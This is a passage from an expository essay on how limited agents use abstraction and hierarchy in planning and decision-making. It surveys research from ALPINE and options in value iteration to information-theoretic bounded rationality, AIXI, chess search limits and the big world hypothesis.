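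Both hierarchies have the downward refinement property, so the planner never backtracks in either. But the bad one fixes an order at the top level that takes a lot of work to follow at lower levels, so the planner takes longer and produces a much worse plan. Without a hierarchy, a planner that prefers to reuse actions already in its plan solves the puzzle in polynomial time.

It would help if the agent could recognise a bad hierarchy before using it. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes ALPINE, a program that builds a hierarchy from the description of a problem and arranges the levels so that filling in details never undoes what a higher level has achieved. The hierarchy depends on the goal. For a robot that moves boxes between rooms, doors are a detail to leave for later, since the robot can open them on the way. If the goal is to close a particular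 door, ALPINE cannot treat that door as a detail. In Knoblock's tests, the program took 0.3 to 4.5 seconds per problem, and planning with its hierarchies took much less search and gave shorter solutions than planning without them.

ALPINE's rule doesn't guarantee that a workable detailed plan exists, and in the lamp puzzle it allows both hierarchies and chooses between them arbitrarily. Backstrom and Jonsson prove that finding a hierarchy that permits a shortest plan, among those ALPINE allows, is NP-hard. An efficient method for this would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee a plan within a constant factor of the shortest.

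*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2019) proves that it is also NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets a standard planning algorithm finish within a given number of rounds, even when every action's outcome is certain. The paper also gives a polynomial-time method for finding approximate answers. NP-hardness results concern the hardest cases, and Knoblock's tests show that a rough method can do well on ordinary ones.

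The total should therefore include the computation used to find the hierarchy. If an agent uses a million operations to find good options and saves 10,000 on each later problem, the savings equal the initial computation after 100 problems. A resource-bounded agent that faces a problem only once may do better to search directly.

Layers can also fail to save computation when the agent needs a guaranteed optimal solution. In a common method, the planner drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the length of the best solution to this relaxed problem to guide its search. If the relaxed problem is itself hard, the planner can relax it further, which produces a stack of layers. Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (2018) show that searching through such a stack doesn't reduce the work of finding an optimal solution, unless some feature of a relaxed problem lets the planner solve it with less work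 than plain search. A layer that only drops constraints leaves the agent with another large search, so to save work it must also divide the problem or allow a shortcut.

### Options and grouped states together

So far the agent has searched forward from its current state. Value iteration, the algorithm that Jinnai and colleagues used, works backwards from rewards. It keeps an estimate of every state's value and repeatedly sweeps through all the states, updating each estimate from those of the states that can follow. With each sweep, a reward affects the estimates of states one action further back. Ho and colleagues explain that options let a reward's effect spread further per sweep, while grouping states leaves fewer to update.

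Ciosek and Silver (2015) measured both effects in *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation*. One of their test problems, Taxi, has 7,001 states, which record the taxi's position, its fuel and its passenger's location. Their options take the taxi to one of five useful locations, and their grouping of states keeps only the taxi's position, which leaves 26 abstract states. All four versions of the algorithm compute the exact optimal values.

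| Version | Sweeps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 11.64 s |
| Options only | 14 | 78.20 s |
| Grouping only | 330 small, 19 full | 11.73 s |
| Both | 17 small, 7 full | 6.55 s |

Options alone reduced the number of sweeps but made the computation almost seven times slower, because the algorithm had to compute what each option does in all 7,001 states. Grouping alone gave the algorithm a rough solution to start from, which saved only three of the full sweeps. With both, the algorithm worked out the options with little computation in the 26 abstract states and then used them in the full problem. It kept enough of the original actions to reach the optimum, so poor options could only slow it down.

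The gain over the best flat method was smaller. The versions in the table all do unnecessary computation to make their comparison fair. Ordinary value iteration solved Taxi in 6.43 seconds, while the fastest version with options and grouping took 4.57. On the 8-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles around a small board, the times were 100.19 and 85.94 seconds. That improvement depended on restricting the option to states near its subgoal. Without the restriction, the version with options and grouping took 109.51 seconds. The researchers also chose the subgoals by hand, so none of these times includes time spent finding them.

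Ciosek and Silver saved more time in Taxi by giving up exactness. When they dropped the fuel level from the description, solving the problem took 2.94 seconds, less than half the time of ordinary value iteration. The resulting policy never sends the taxi to the pump, so the taxi completes its trip only if it starts with enough fuel.

### Layers that reuse results

Value iteration itself depends on an abstraction, one that still gives an exactly optimal plan. Suppose the hiker's 10¹⁶ sequences of steps all stay within 100 spots. Many of them reach the same spot after the same number of steps, and in a Markov decision process the best way to continue doesn't depend on how the hiker got there. The hiker can therefore treat these histories as the same and compute the best continuation only once for each spot and number of remaining steps, by comparing 10 choices. That takes 16 × 100 × 10 = 16,000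 comparisons.

In this calculation, each layer consists of finished results that the next layer uses many times. Raising a number to the 1,024th power is a simpler case from arithmetic. It takes 1,023 multiplications if we multiply by the original number each time, but ten if we square the number, then square the result, and so on.

Neural networks can save work in the same way. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed rule to it, such as the common rule of replacing negative sums with zero. Each layer takes the previous layer's results as its inputs, and the network's depth is its number of layers. A single layer of these units can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy if it is large enough, so depth matters only because it can reduce the number of units needed.

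Telgarsky (2016) proved in *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks* that the reduction can be exponential. The idea resembles folding a strip of paper. If you fold the strip in half ten times, punch one hole through the stack, and unfold it, the strip has 1,024 holes. Making the same holes in a flat strip would take 1,024 separate punches.

The function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half equals 2x up to the midpoint and 2 − 2x after it. Its graph has two straight pieces, and two units can compute it. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers of two units each produce a zigzag of 1,024 pieces. With only one layer, each unit can add at most one bend, so the same zigzag needs at least 1,023 units instead of 20. Twenty folds take 40 units in twenty layers but more than a million in one layer.

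Telgarsky's theorem extends this to networks that are merely less deep, and to approximations. For every k, there are networks with on the order of k³ layers and a constant number of units per layer that a network with on the order of k layers cannot approximate without at least on the order of 2^k units. The deep network computes the same function with far fewer units because each fold acts on everything the earlier folds have produced, not because it describes anything more coarsely.

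The theorem shows that such functions exist, but not that they are common. Ten folds and one punch can make only very regular patterns. Most patterns of holes in 1,024 positions have no regularity to exploit, so folding the strip gives no advantage in making them.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) studied a broader class of functions in *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*. These functions are hierarchical compositions, built from small functions that feed into others. For example, a function of eight variables might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two, using seven two-variable functions in all. To approximate a general function of d variables within an error ε, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−d/m) units, where m measures how smooth the function is. A deep network whose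 layers match the composition needs on the order of (d − 1)ε^(−2/m).

With d = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs 10⁸ units and the deep one needs 700, ignoring constant factors. The deep network's exponent depends on the size of the largest part rather than the whole, just as the hiker's search depended on the length of a stretch. If all eight variables interact directly, one of the small functions must take all eight as inputs, and the estimate for the deep network rises to 10⁸.

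## Choosing the level of detail for a given budget

A hiker with a minute to think should use a rougher picture of the forest than a hiker with an hour. Russell and Subramanian's agent could choose only among procedures that someone had already supplied. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) proposes a model in which the levels of detail arise from the agent's own limits. They hypothesize that an agent without the processing power to respond differently to every situation must treat some situations alike.

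In the model, w is a state of the world, a is an action, and U(w, a) is the utility of that action in that state. A policy p(a|w) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(w, a)] − (1/β) × I(W; A)

The first term is the expected utility, averaged over the states according to how often they occur. I(W; A) is the mutual information between states and actions, which measures how much someone could learn about the state by seeing the action:

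I(W; A) = Σ p(w) p(a|w) ln [p(a|w) / p(a)]

The sum runs over all states and actions, and p(a) is the overall frequency of action a. An agent that takes the same action in every state has a mutual information of zero. If there are 12 equally likely states and the agent takes a different action in each, the mutual information is ln 12, or about 2.48 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

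The number β is called the inverse temperature, a term from thermodynamics. Its reciprocal, 1/β, is the utility subtracted for each nat of information the agent uses. When β is close to zero, this penalty is so large that the agent ignores the state, and when β is infinite, there is no penalty.

Mutual information appears here because the agent starts with a habit, a fixed set of probabilities for its actions, and has to depart from it to suit the situation. Genewein and colleagues measure each departure by the relative entropy between the habit and the final policy. The average departure is smallest when the habit matches the agent's average behaviour, and it then equals the mutual information between situation and action. Engineers use the same mathematics, called rate-distortion theory, to decide what to discard when a channel can't carry a whole signal.

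Two equations describe the best policy:

p(a|w) = p(a) e^(βU(w, a)) / Z(w)

p(a) = Σ p(w) p(a|w), summed over all states w

In the first equation, the agent multiplies its habitual probability for each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's utility in the present state, then divides by Z(w) so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the second, the habit is the average of the agent's policy over all the states. Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so Genewein and colleagues guess a habit, compute the policy from it, average that policy to get a new habit, and repeat. This procedure, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, always converges to the best policy in the model described so far, provided that the first guess doesn't rule out any action the best policy uses.

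*Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) describes an agent that faces one of two equally likely tasks. Each task has a specialist action worth 1 in that task and nothing in the other, and a compromise action is worth 0.7 in both. The habit starts with a probability of one third for each action. When β is 1, the first round raises the compromise's probability to 35.1 per cent, and after 100 rounds it is above 99.9 per cent. When β is 3, the compromise's probability falls towards zero, and the agent picks the right specialist about 95 per cent of the time. Genewein and Braun found that the switch from the compromise to the specialists happens when 1/β is about 0.55, or β is about 1.8.

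### A shop with twelve items

Genewein and colleagues use a shop's recommender system to illustrate how several levels of abstraction emerge. The system sees what a customer has bought and recommends something else. The best recommendation is specific to the item, such as a laptop sleeve for a laptop, and is worth 3. The best-selling product in the item's category (computers) is worth 2.2, and the best-seller in its super-category (electronics) is worth 1.6. A recommendation that doesn't match the purchase is worth nothing.

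In a simplified version, 12 equally popular items fall into four categories of three, which form two super-categories of six, and the system never randomises. If it uses n different recommendations equally often, its mutual information is ln n. If it gives everybody the same recommendation, its best choice is one super-category's best-seller, which suits half the customers and gives an average utility of 0.8. The last four columns give the utility minus the penalty for information.

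| Recommendations used | Utility | Information (nats) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One per super-category | 1.6 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| One per category | 2.2 | 1.39 | −0.57 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| One per item | 3.0 | 2.48 | −1.97 | 0.52 | 1.09 | 1.76 |

As β rises, the best choice moves down the table one row at a time. Telling the two super-categories apart adds 0.8 to the utility and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the information. This is worthwhile once 0.69/β is less than 0.8, which requires a β above about 0.87. Separating the categories adds 0.6 to the utility and another 0.69 nats to the information, so it becomes worthwhile above about 1.16. Separating the items adds 0.8 to the utility and ln 3, or 1.10 nats, to the information, and becomes worthwhile above about 1.37.

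A level in the catalogue may not be worth using. If a category's best-seller had a utility of 2.1 instead of 2.2, the system would switch directly from super-categories to single items at a β of about 1.28, without using the categories. Which levels are useful therefore depends on the utilities, not on how similar the items are in other respects.

The system in the paper can randomise, and its catalogue of 13 items is slightly lopsided. As Genewein and colleagues raised β, the set of recommendations in use stayed the same over long stretches and then changed abruptly. Most of these stretches corresponded to a level of abstraction. Within each stretch, the system chose among its recommendations less and less randomly. At β = 1.3 it recommended by category for all but the last three items on the list, which agrees well with the simplified calculation.

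Randomising shifts the boundaries. In the 12-item shop, the two equations give about 0.97 for the move to categories and about 1.33 for the move to single items. The first boundary disappears. Near β = 0, the system picks one of the two super-category best-sellers at random, and it picks the right one more often as β grows.

### Free information

With infinite β, the agent takes the best action in every state, so it has to draw every distinction that affects which action is best, but it can ignore the rest. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that meets other animals of nine sizes. The three smallest are prey, and each calls for its own hunting pattern. The three medium-sized ones are also prey, but ambush works for all of them. The three largest are predators, and the only sensible response is to flee.

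This agent has two stages. The first turns the other animal's true size into a percept, and the second chooses an action from the percept alone. Each stage has its own penalty for processing information. When the penalties were low (a β of 8 for perception and 10 for action), the best first stage distinguished every small size but grouped all the medium sizes together and all the large sizes together. If all nine sizes are equally common, this takes 2.1 bits, compared with 3.2 bits for telling every size apart. Even without the finer distinctions, the agent achieved the highest expected utility possible in the task.

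When Genewein and colleagues more heavily penalized the computation used to choose an action, the agent stopped responding differently to small and medium prey. Its percepts then separated only predators from prey, and it had no use for a concept of a medium-sized animal. In this example, more processing power gives the agent an additional concept.

Genewein and Braun explain why an agent still ignores useless distinctions even as β grows without limit. If two states share a best action, using it in both gives the same utility as using different best actions but requires less information, so any positive penalty on information favours the shared action. In one of their examples, an agent colours cells on a three-by-three grid. One task rewards it for colouring as many cells as possible while leaving a row and a column white, and 9 patterns achieve the maximum. Another task accepts any of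 the 126 patterns with exactly four coloured cells. The 9 patterns all have four coloured cells, so the agent uses them for both tasks and ignores the other 117. If the penalty were exactly zero, the agent would have no reason to prefer or avoid reusing the 9 patterns.

### Rooms and maps

Abel studied a similar trade-off in a version of Four Rooms, where an agent makes a long series of moves rather than the single decision in the shop. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of an 11-by-11 grid and earns 1 for reaching the top right. An existing expert policy takes the best route, except for a random action 5 per cent of the time. Abel's algorithm groups the states and assigns each group a policy, which may be random. It minimises the entropy of the groups (the average information needed to specify which group the agent is in) plus β times the average divergence of the agent's choices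 from the expert's. Here too, a higher β favours accuracy over simplicity.

Abel ran the algorithm 500 times with values of β from 0 to 4. At β = 0 it generally merged the whole grid into one state, and the best policies it found earned about 0.45 less than the expert. Two abstract states were enough for a policy nearly as good as the expert's. At β = 1 it produced four states, which roughly correspond to the four directions of movement. At β = 20 it produced many more, although the policy could not improve any further. Abel attributes the extra states to weaker pressure to compress. An agent with plenty of resources can therefore keep distinctions it doesn't need, because removing them gains it little.

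The groupings also affected how quickly an agent could learn. Abel tested them with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience. With 100 attempts at the task, the agent did best with an intermediate grouping, the one for β = 1. With 1,000 attempts, Q-learning on the ungrouped grid eventually overtook all the grouped versions, but it needed more experience to reach a good policy than the agent with the β = 1 grouping. The best level of detail therefore became finer as the agent's data grew, even though its processing power stayed the same. However, the agents with groupings had an advantage because Abel built the groupings from a policy that already solved the problem.

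An agent doesn't need the same level of detail everywhere. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2019), in *Q-Search Trees*, start with a map of 128 by 128 cells, each with a probability of containing an obstacle. They represent it as a quadtree, which begins as a single square and can split any square into quarters, down to single cells. The best tree maximises the information it keeps about obstacles minus 1/β times the information it keeps about location.

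Splitting a square adds two bits of location information, because the agent has to register which of four quarters it is in. If two of the quarters are solid rock and two are clear, the split removes one bit of uncertainty about obstacles, so it is worthwhile when β is above 2. If two quarters have a 40 per cent chance of an obstacle and two have a 60 per cent chance, the split removes only 0.029 bits and is worthwhile only when β is above about 69. If everything inside the square is the same, splitting it is not worthwhile at any finite β. Consistent with this, Larsson and colleagues found that the number of squares rises with β and that the most informative regions gain detail first.

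Their first algorithm makes the split with the largest net gain at each step and stops when no single split has a positive net gain. It can stop too early. For example, if a square of 16 cells has a chequerboard pattern of rock and clear ground, each quarter is half rock, like the whole square, so the first split gives no information about where the rock is. A second round of splits separates all the rock from the clear ground, and the two rounds together have a positive net gain when β is above 4. A second algorithm, Q-tree search, counts the gains from later splits before deciding on the first one. Larsson and colleagues prove that it finds the best tree when it starts from the single undivided square.

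The method maximises information about obstacles rather than reward, so at high β a hiker's map would show every boulder, including those far from any sensible route. Giving more weight to the part of the map that matters directs the detail there. When Larsson and colleagues concentrated the weight around one spot, the algorithm added detail only around that spot.

### Two stages of decision

Genewein and colleagues extend their model to a two-level hierarchy of decisions. The agent first chooses a range of plausible actions and then picks one from it, much as a general practitioner chooses a specialist and the specialist chooses a treatment. Their example has one heart disease and two lung diseases, each with two types. An automated test determines the first decision, and a specialist makes the second.

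The best division of labour between the test and the specialists depends on how common the diseases are. If all six types are equally common and the budget is small, the test separates the three diseases, and the specialists use their entire budget to distinguish the two types of heart disease. If heart disease is more common, the test itself identifies the type of heart disease and groups the lung diseases together.

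To treat every type correctly, the system has to process about 2.6 bits. Suppose a single large processor can do this, but each bit it processes reduces utility by 1/10 of a unit, or 0.26 in total. With smaller processors the reduction is only 1/15 per bit, but none can handle more than 1.58 bits, just enough to distinguish three cases. A hierarchy in which one small processor identifies the disease and another the type achieves the same result and reduces utility by only 0.17.

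This advantage lasts only while efficient processing capacity is scarce. When Genewein and colleagues let the first stage distinguish six cases instead of three, that stage did all the processing. In general, their model uses both stages only if the first is more efficient but too small to do the job alone. An agent with enough efficient capacity in a single stage would drop this hierarchy, although it would still treat states with the same best action alike. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether hierarchies have other advantages, but suggest that the upper levels might need little adjustment in a changing environment and might carry over to new tasks.

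The results for agents with two stages are also less certain than those for the shop. There is no proof that alternating between the equations finds the best solution, and Genewein and colleagues report that the outcome sometimes depended on the starting guess.

### Information and computing time

Mutual information measures how closely an agent's actions depend on the state, but not how much computation the agent needs to choose them. The answer to whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a single bit, but finding it may require an enormous search. Copying a 1,000-digit number involves more than 3,300 bits and hardly any computation. A model that measures difficulty in bits would therefore rank the chess question as easier than the copying.

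Genewein and colleagues connect the two quantities through sampling. Suppose an agent draws actions at random from its habit until it accepts one, and accepts each with probability e^(β(U − T)), where T is an aspiration level at least as high as the best available utility. The agent's choices then follow exactly the policy in the first equation. The average number of draws is e^(βT)/Z(w), which is at least the exponential of the relative entropy between the habit and the policy. In the shop, an agent whose habit gives all 12 specific recommendations equal probability needs about 12 draws to find the right one, and the information is ln 12. Choosing among four categories takes about four draws, and the information is ln 4.

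As β increases, the average number of draws levels off at 12 if T is exactly 3, the highest utility available. If T is 3.5, the agent keeps rejecting good recommendations, and the average rises exponentially with β, to about 32 draws at β = 2 and 1,800 at β = 10.

This reply gives the price of information a computational meaning for one kind of agent. But the agent has to know the utility of each action it draws, and in chess finding that utility is the hard part. Mutual information also doesn't measure the reduction in computation from dividing a problem into parts. If each of the hiker's 10¹⁶ sequences of steps is equally likely to be the right one, finding it requires about 37 nats, and sampling whole sequences takes 10¹⁶ draws on average. A hiker who knows the four subgoals can sample each stretch separately, which takes only 40,000 draws on average. Both hikers take the same steps in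 the same circumstances, so their mutual information is identical.

Genewein and colleagues accept part of this objection. They describe mutual information as a lower bound that holds for any implementation, and say that a less efficient implementation should have a larger penalty per bit. They also concede that this penalty can be hard to determine in practice, and that their measure can't be used directly to analyse a particular implementation.

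Finding the efficient policy also takes computation. The alternating algorithm evaluates every combination of state and action. In the 12-item shop, there are 12 purchases and 18 possible recommendations, or 216 combinations. An agent that already had all 216 utilities could look up the best recommendation. The model is therefore more useful as a standard for judging limited agents than as a way for them to find their own abstractions.

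### How people choose

Psychologists have compared people with standards of this kind. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) proposes that people plan by first selecting which parts of the situation to think about, a process it calls value-guided construal. The ideal construal, or simplified version of the task, balances the quality of the resulting plan against its own complexity. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which builds on this idea, gives the example of a driver who wants to overtake. A construal that contains only the car in front is simple, but it could lead to a crash with another car in the passing lane. Including the other cars produces a better plan, which can justify the extra complexity.

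The original experiments used mazes with obstacles. The model's predictions, which the researchers registered in advance, helped explain which obstacles people were aware of and which they could recall. This supports the view that people leave out details that are less relevant to the plan. The experiments used small, artificial problems and left open how time limits and the amount of computation required affect which construal people choose.

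Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun (2019) varied such limits directly in *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Eleven people, one of them the lead author, watched half-second clips of moving dots, some of which traced an ellipse. After each clip, they pressed one of 21 buttons to report how round the ellipse was. Twelve narrow buttons each covered one degree of roundness, six were wider, and three were very wide. A correct answer earned 1 point with a narrow button, 0.8 with a wider one, and 0.6 with a very wide one. A wrong answer earned nothing.

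The researchers made the ellipse easy, moderately hard or very hard to see, and gave participants either 5 seconds or 450 milliseconds to respond. Each participant completed 600 trials in each of the six conditions. A simple computer program could identify every ellipse correctly even in the hardest clips, so the clips always contained enough information and the difficulty lay in processing it.

As the model predicts, people chose wider buttons as conditions became harder. The mutual information between ellipses and answers fell both when the ellipse was harder to see and when people had less time. The average score fell significantly only when the ellipse was harder to see. That drop was small because people partly made up for poorer perception by giving coarser answers.

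However, people fell well short of the ideal. Lindig-León and colleagues calculated the best scores an agent could achieve with no information and with the same mutual information as people had. People's scores were about 70 per cent of the way from the first to the second. Their scores rose by 0.22 points for each additional bit, close to the 0.21 that the model gives for an ideal agent. The 0.21 mostly reflects the payment scheme, in which each narrower row of buttons requires one more bit and earns 0.2 points more.

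The pattern of answers also differed from the model's. An ideal agent never mixes more than two neighbouring levels, but people spread their answers over all three. When they missed, they tended to press buttons close to the right one. They also used the narrow buttons more for ellipses near either end of the scale. Lindig-León and colleagues added fixed habits, attitudes to risk, a preference for near misses and bell-shaped errors to the model. Each addition accounted for some of these differences, but none also matched how people moved between levels.

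The study had only eleven participants, though each completed 3,600 trials. They all went through the conditions in the same order, from easiest to hardest, so that improvement with practice would work against the effect the researchers expected. Fatigue would add to that effect, and spreading the roughly seven hours over two days may not have removed it entirely.

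## What more computation buys, and where it stops

In the ellipse experiment, people gave coarser answers as the task got harder. An agent with unlimited computation would never have to simplify to save effort. AIXI, a mathematical model of such an agent that Marcus Hutter set out in the early 2000s, weighs every computable explanation of its observations and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. It uses Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s.

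### An agent with unlimited computation

Solomonoff induction predicts the next observation in four steps:

1. Consider every program for a universal computer, which is a machine that can run any program.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. This is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.
3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the observations so far.
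4. Give each possible next observation a probability in proportion to the total weight of the remaining programs that output it.

Suppose the observations so far are 010101 and only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 01 three times, then only 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so the next observation is 0 with probability 8/9.

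Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* why this method can learn to predict as well as any algorithm. If an ℓ-bit program can carry out a rival algorithm, the weighted mixture includes that program, so it gives every sequence of observations at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability the rival gives it. Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, so the mixture's total surprise exceeds the rival's by at most ℓ bits. For a 1,000-bit rival and a million observations, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per observation on average.

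AIXI adds actions and rewards. At step k it chooses

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The maxima run over the agent's actions from the present step to a final step m. The sums between them run over the observations and rewards that could follow each action. The last sum runs over every program q that would output exactly those observations and rewards, as well as all the past ones, in response to the agent's actions. AIXI weights the total reward in each possible future by the programs that would produce it. It works out the best final action first, then the best action one step earlier given that choice, and so on back to the present.

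If the hiker has 10 possible actions at each step and the forest has 10 possible responses, looking 16 steps ahead means considering 10³² futures. For each one, AIXI sums over infinitely many programs. It has no lossy summaries, because it never groups histories to save effort, and no built-in hierarchy of options or subgoals. It may still have high-level concepts, because it gives short programs the most weight, and a short program for the forest might well contain something that stands for the river. Describing the river once takes fewer bits than describing every wet spot separately.

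No computer, however large, can run AIXI. To discard the right programs, the agent has to know what each one outputs, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them. A 10-bit program that has run for a trillion steps without output may still reproduce every observation, and its weight would be large enough to change the prediction. A real machine can improve its estimates by running more programs for longer, but it cannot in general determine how far off they still are.

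The guarantee also covers only predictions, not actions. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the known proofs that AIXI and its variants act well assume the true environment is among the programs the agent considers.

### Deeper search in chess

With a finite budget, the benefit of more computation depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that searches all of them must examine about 35^d positions to look d half-moves (moves by one player) ahead. Multiplying the computation by c therefore adds log c / log 35 half-moves.

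A program can save work by pruning. Once it finds a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it always tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only roughly the square root of the full number of positions, so it can search twice as deep with the same computation.

| Increase in computation | Further half-moves, full search | Further half-moves, ideal pruning |
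|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 10⁶ times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 10¹² times | 7.8 | 15.5 |

A program that stops searching before the end of the game has to estimate who is winning, for example by counting the pieces. That estimate is a lossy summary of everything that could happen afterwards. With a trillion times more computation, the program can search about 8 or 16 half-moves deeper before making the estimate, but it still needs one unless every line of play ends by then.

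The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002) that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. If each operation examined one chess position, a full search from the start of the game would reach about 78 half-moves. That is about two short of the end of a game with 40 moves per player, which has about 3 × 10¹²³ possible sequences. If each position took 1,000 operations, the search would reach only about two fewer half-moves.

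With ideal pruning, searching 80 half-moves ahead means examining about 10⁶² positions, which is well within Lloyd's limit. But a machine that examined 10¹⁸ positions per second would take about 10⁴⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

Recognising repeated positions saves far more. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10⁴³ positions, so the 80-half-move sequences outnumber the positions by a factor of about 10⁸⁰. A program can merge sequences that reach the same position, as the hiker merged routes to the same spot, except where a few rules depend on the history of the game. This lossless abstraction helps more than any realistic increase in computing power, although 10⁴³ positions are still too many for any existing machine to store.

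Layers also affect how much further an agent can plan with more computation. A hiker who searches every sequence of steps, with 10 choices at each step, can plan only 12 steps further with 10¹² times as much computation. If the hiker instead uses many levels of subgoals that meet Knoblock's conditions, the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan, so the same increase allows a plan 10¹² times as long. More computation therefore increases the advantage of layers for long plans.

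### An agent inside its world

The chess program is separate from the game it plays, and the rules don't change when it gets a bigger computer. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to show how a real agent differs from this kind. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence, so, like the hiker in the forest, she can't store every detail of it.

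Suppose Emmy's memory holds 10 bits, and the whole world, including her memory, holds 30. The world has 2³⁰ possible states and her memory has 2¹⁰, so each state of her memory has to stand for about a million states of the world on average. Her memory is therefore necessarily a state abstraction. She could turn more of the world into memory, but as long as anything remains outside it, some states of the world will look the same to her.

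The count assumes that the 30 bits can occur in any combination. If the world follows simple laws from a simple beginning, Emmy might be able to store an exact description of both. Demski and Garrabrant allow for this, but point out that she might be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. Similarly, a player can know all the rules of chess, which fit on a few pages, without knowing who wins.

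Because an agent is part of the world, its predictions can also affect what it is predicting. In one of their examples, someone maps a road that is still under construction, while the builders read the map and deliberately build the road differently. No map of that road can be accurate, however much computation goes into making it.

A similar problem arises when two agents try to predict each other by simulation. The first has to simulate the second, which is simulating the first, and this never ends. A reflective oracle is a formal solution. It answers questions about what programs will do, and randomises when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. But the agents that use it need unlimited processing power, as AIXI does.

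An agent that can't represent the truth may never settle on a good approximation. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent assumes it lands heads either 40 or 60 per cent of the time. The agent starts with even odds, then multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5 after each head and divides them by 1.5 after each tail. A surplus of ten heads or ten tails is common in 100 tosses, and it makes the agent 98 per cent sure of one of the two false rates. With more tosses, the agent's confidence will swing back and forth between them forever.

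### Whether a growing agent can catch up

The big world hypothesis, a related idea from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024), holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The agent can't perceive the environment's full state or store the value or best action for every state, so it has to make good decisions with limited understanding.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) explains why Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computing power grows. Better technology produces more detailed data, which is harder to simulate. Jeen gives the example of phone cameras, which can produce more data in one week than the entire training set of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. More computation also makes other agents more complex. An agent simulating a game of Go can treat a beginner's moves as almost random, but it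 has to model a much more complicated policy if the opponent is AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human.

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) helps test these arguments because it defines a world as small or big relative to the agent's memory. In its model, an agent tries to learn which of N possible states the world is in, and the true state never changes. In each round, the agent guesses, receives a noisy signal, and moves to one of M memory states, which determines the next guess. With unlimited memory, the agent would eventually learn the true state.

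One workable design has a central memory state and a branch of further states for each possibility. Signals that favour the possibility on the current branch move the person outward, and contrary signals sometimes move the person back toward the centre. The distance from the centre represents how confident the person is. With 101 memory states, each branch has ten states if there are 10 possibilities but only two if there are 50, and on such short branches a few misleading signals can undo everything the person has learned.

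Leung examines what happens as the number of possibilities, N, and the amount of memory, M, both grow, when a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. If N grows in proportion to M raised to a power below 1, the loss from limited memory falls to zero. If N grows in proportion to M or faster, the person ends up ignoring almost all the possibilities under any design. The loss then approaches 1, the highest possible, when no small group of possibilities is especially likely. Doubling the memory whenever the number of possibilities doubles does not prevent this. These results assume that no single signal is decisive and that most possibilities remain distinguishable.

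The model supports the argument about other agents, because a rival with more computing power can use more strategies that each call for a different response, which increases N. If N grows as fast as M, the agent doesn't catch up. The argument about sharper sensors is weaker, because the memory Leung's design needs depends on the number of possibilities, not the number of different signals. Every possibility in the model also has its own best guess, so N counts only differences that affect what the person should do. A sharper camera shows the hiker more detail but doesn't add routes across the river.

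Many tasks are small worlds, where an agent with enough computation can consider every possibility. Leung proves that for a fixed set of possibilities, a person with enough memory ignores none of them. Noughts and crosses has at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements of the board, and any phone can store the best move for each, so an agent can play it without abstraction. Researchers have completely solved some much larger board games.

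*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which no agent can outgrow its environment. The environment can simulate any program, and each part of it changes according to its immediate surroundings. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a pattern in a finite region of the grid. Some of its cells receive input, some produce output, and the rest store its internal state.

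However large that region is, it is finite, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent can't realise. This is a weak constraint by itself, since a hiker doesn't need to be capable of every possible sequence of steps to reach camp. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give the agent a goal for which its capacity always matters. They call it interactivity and define it as

K(future) − K(future | past)

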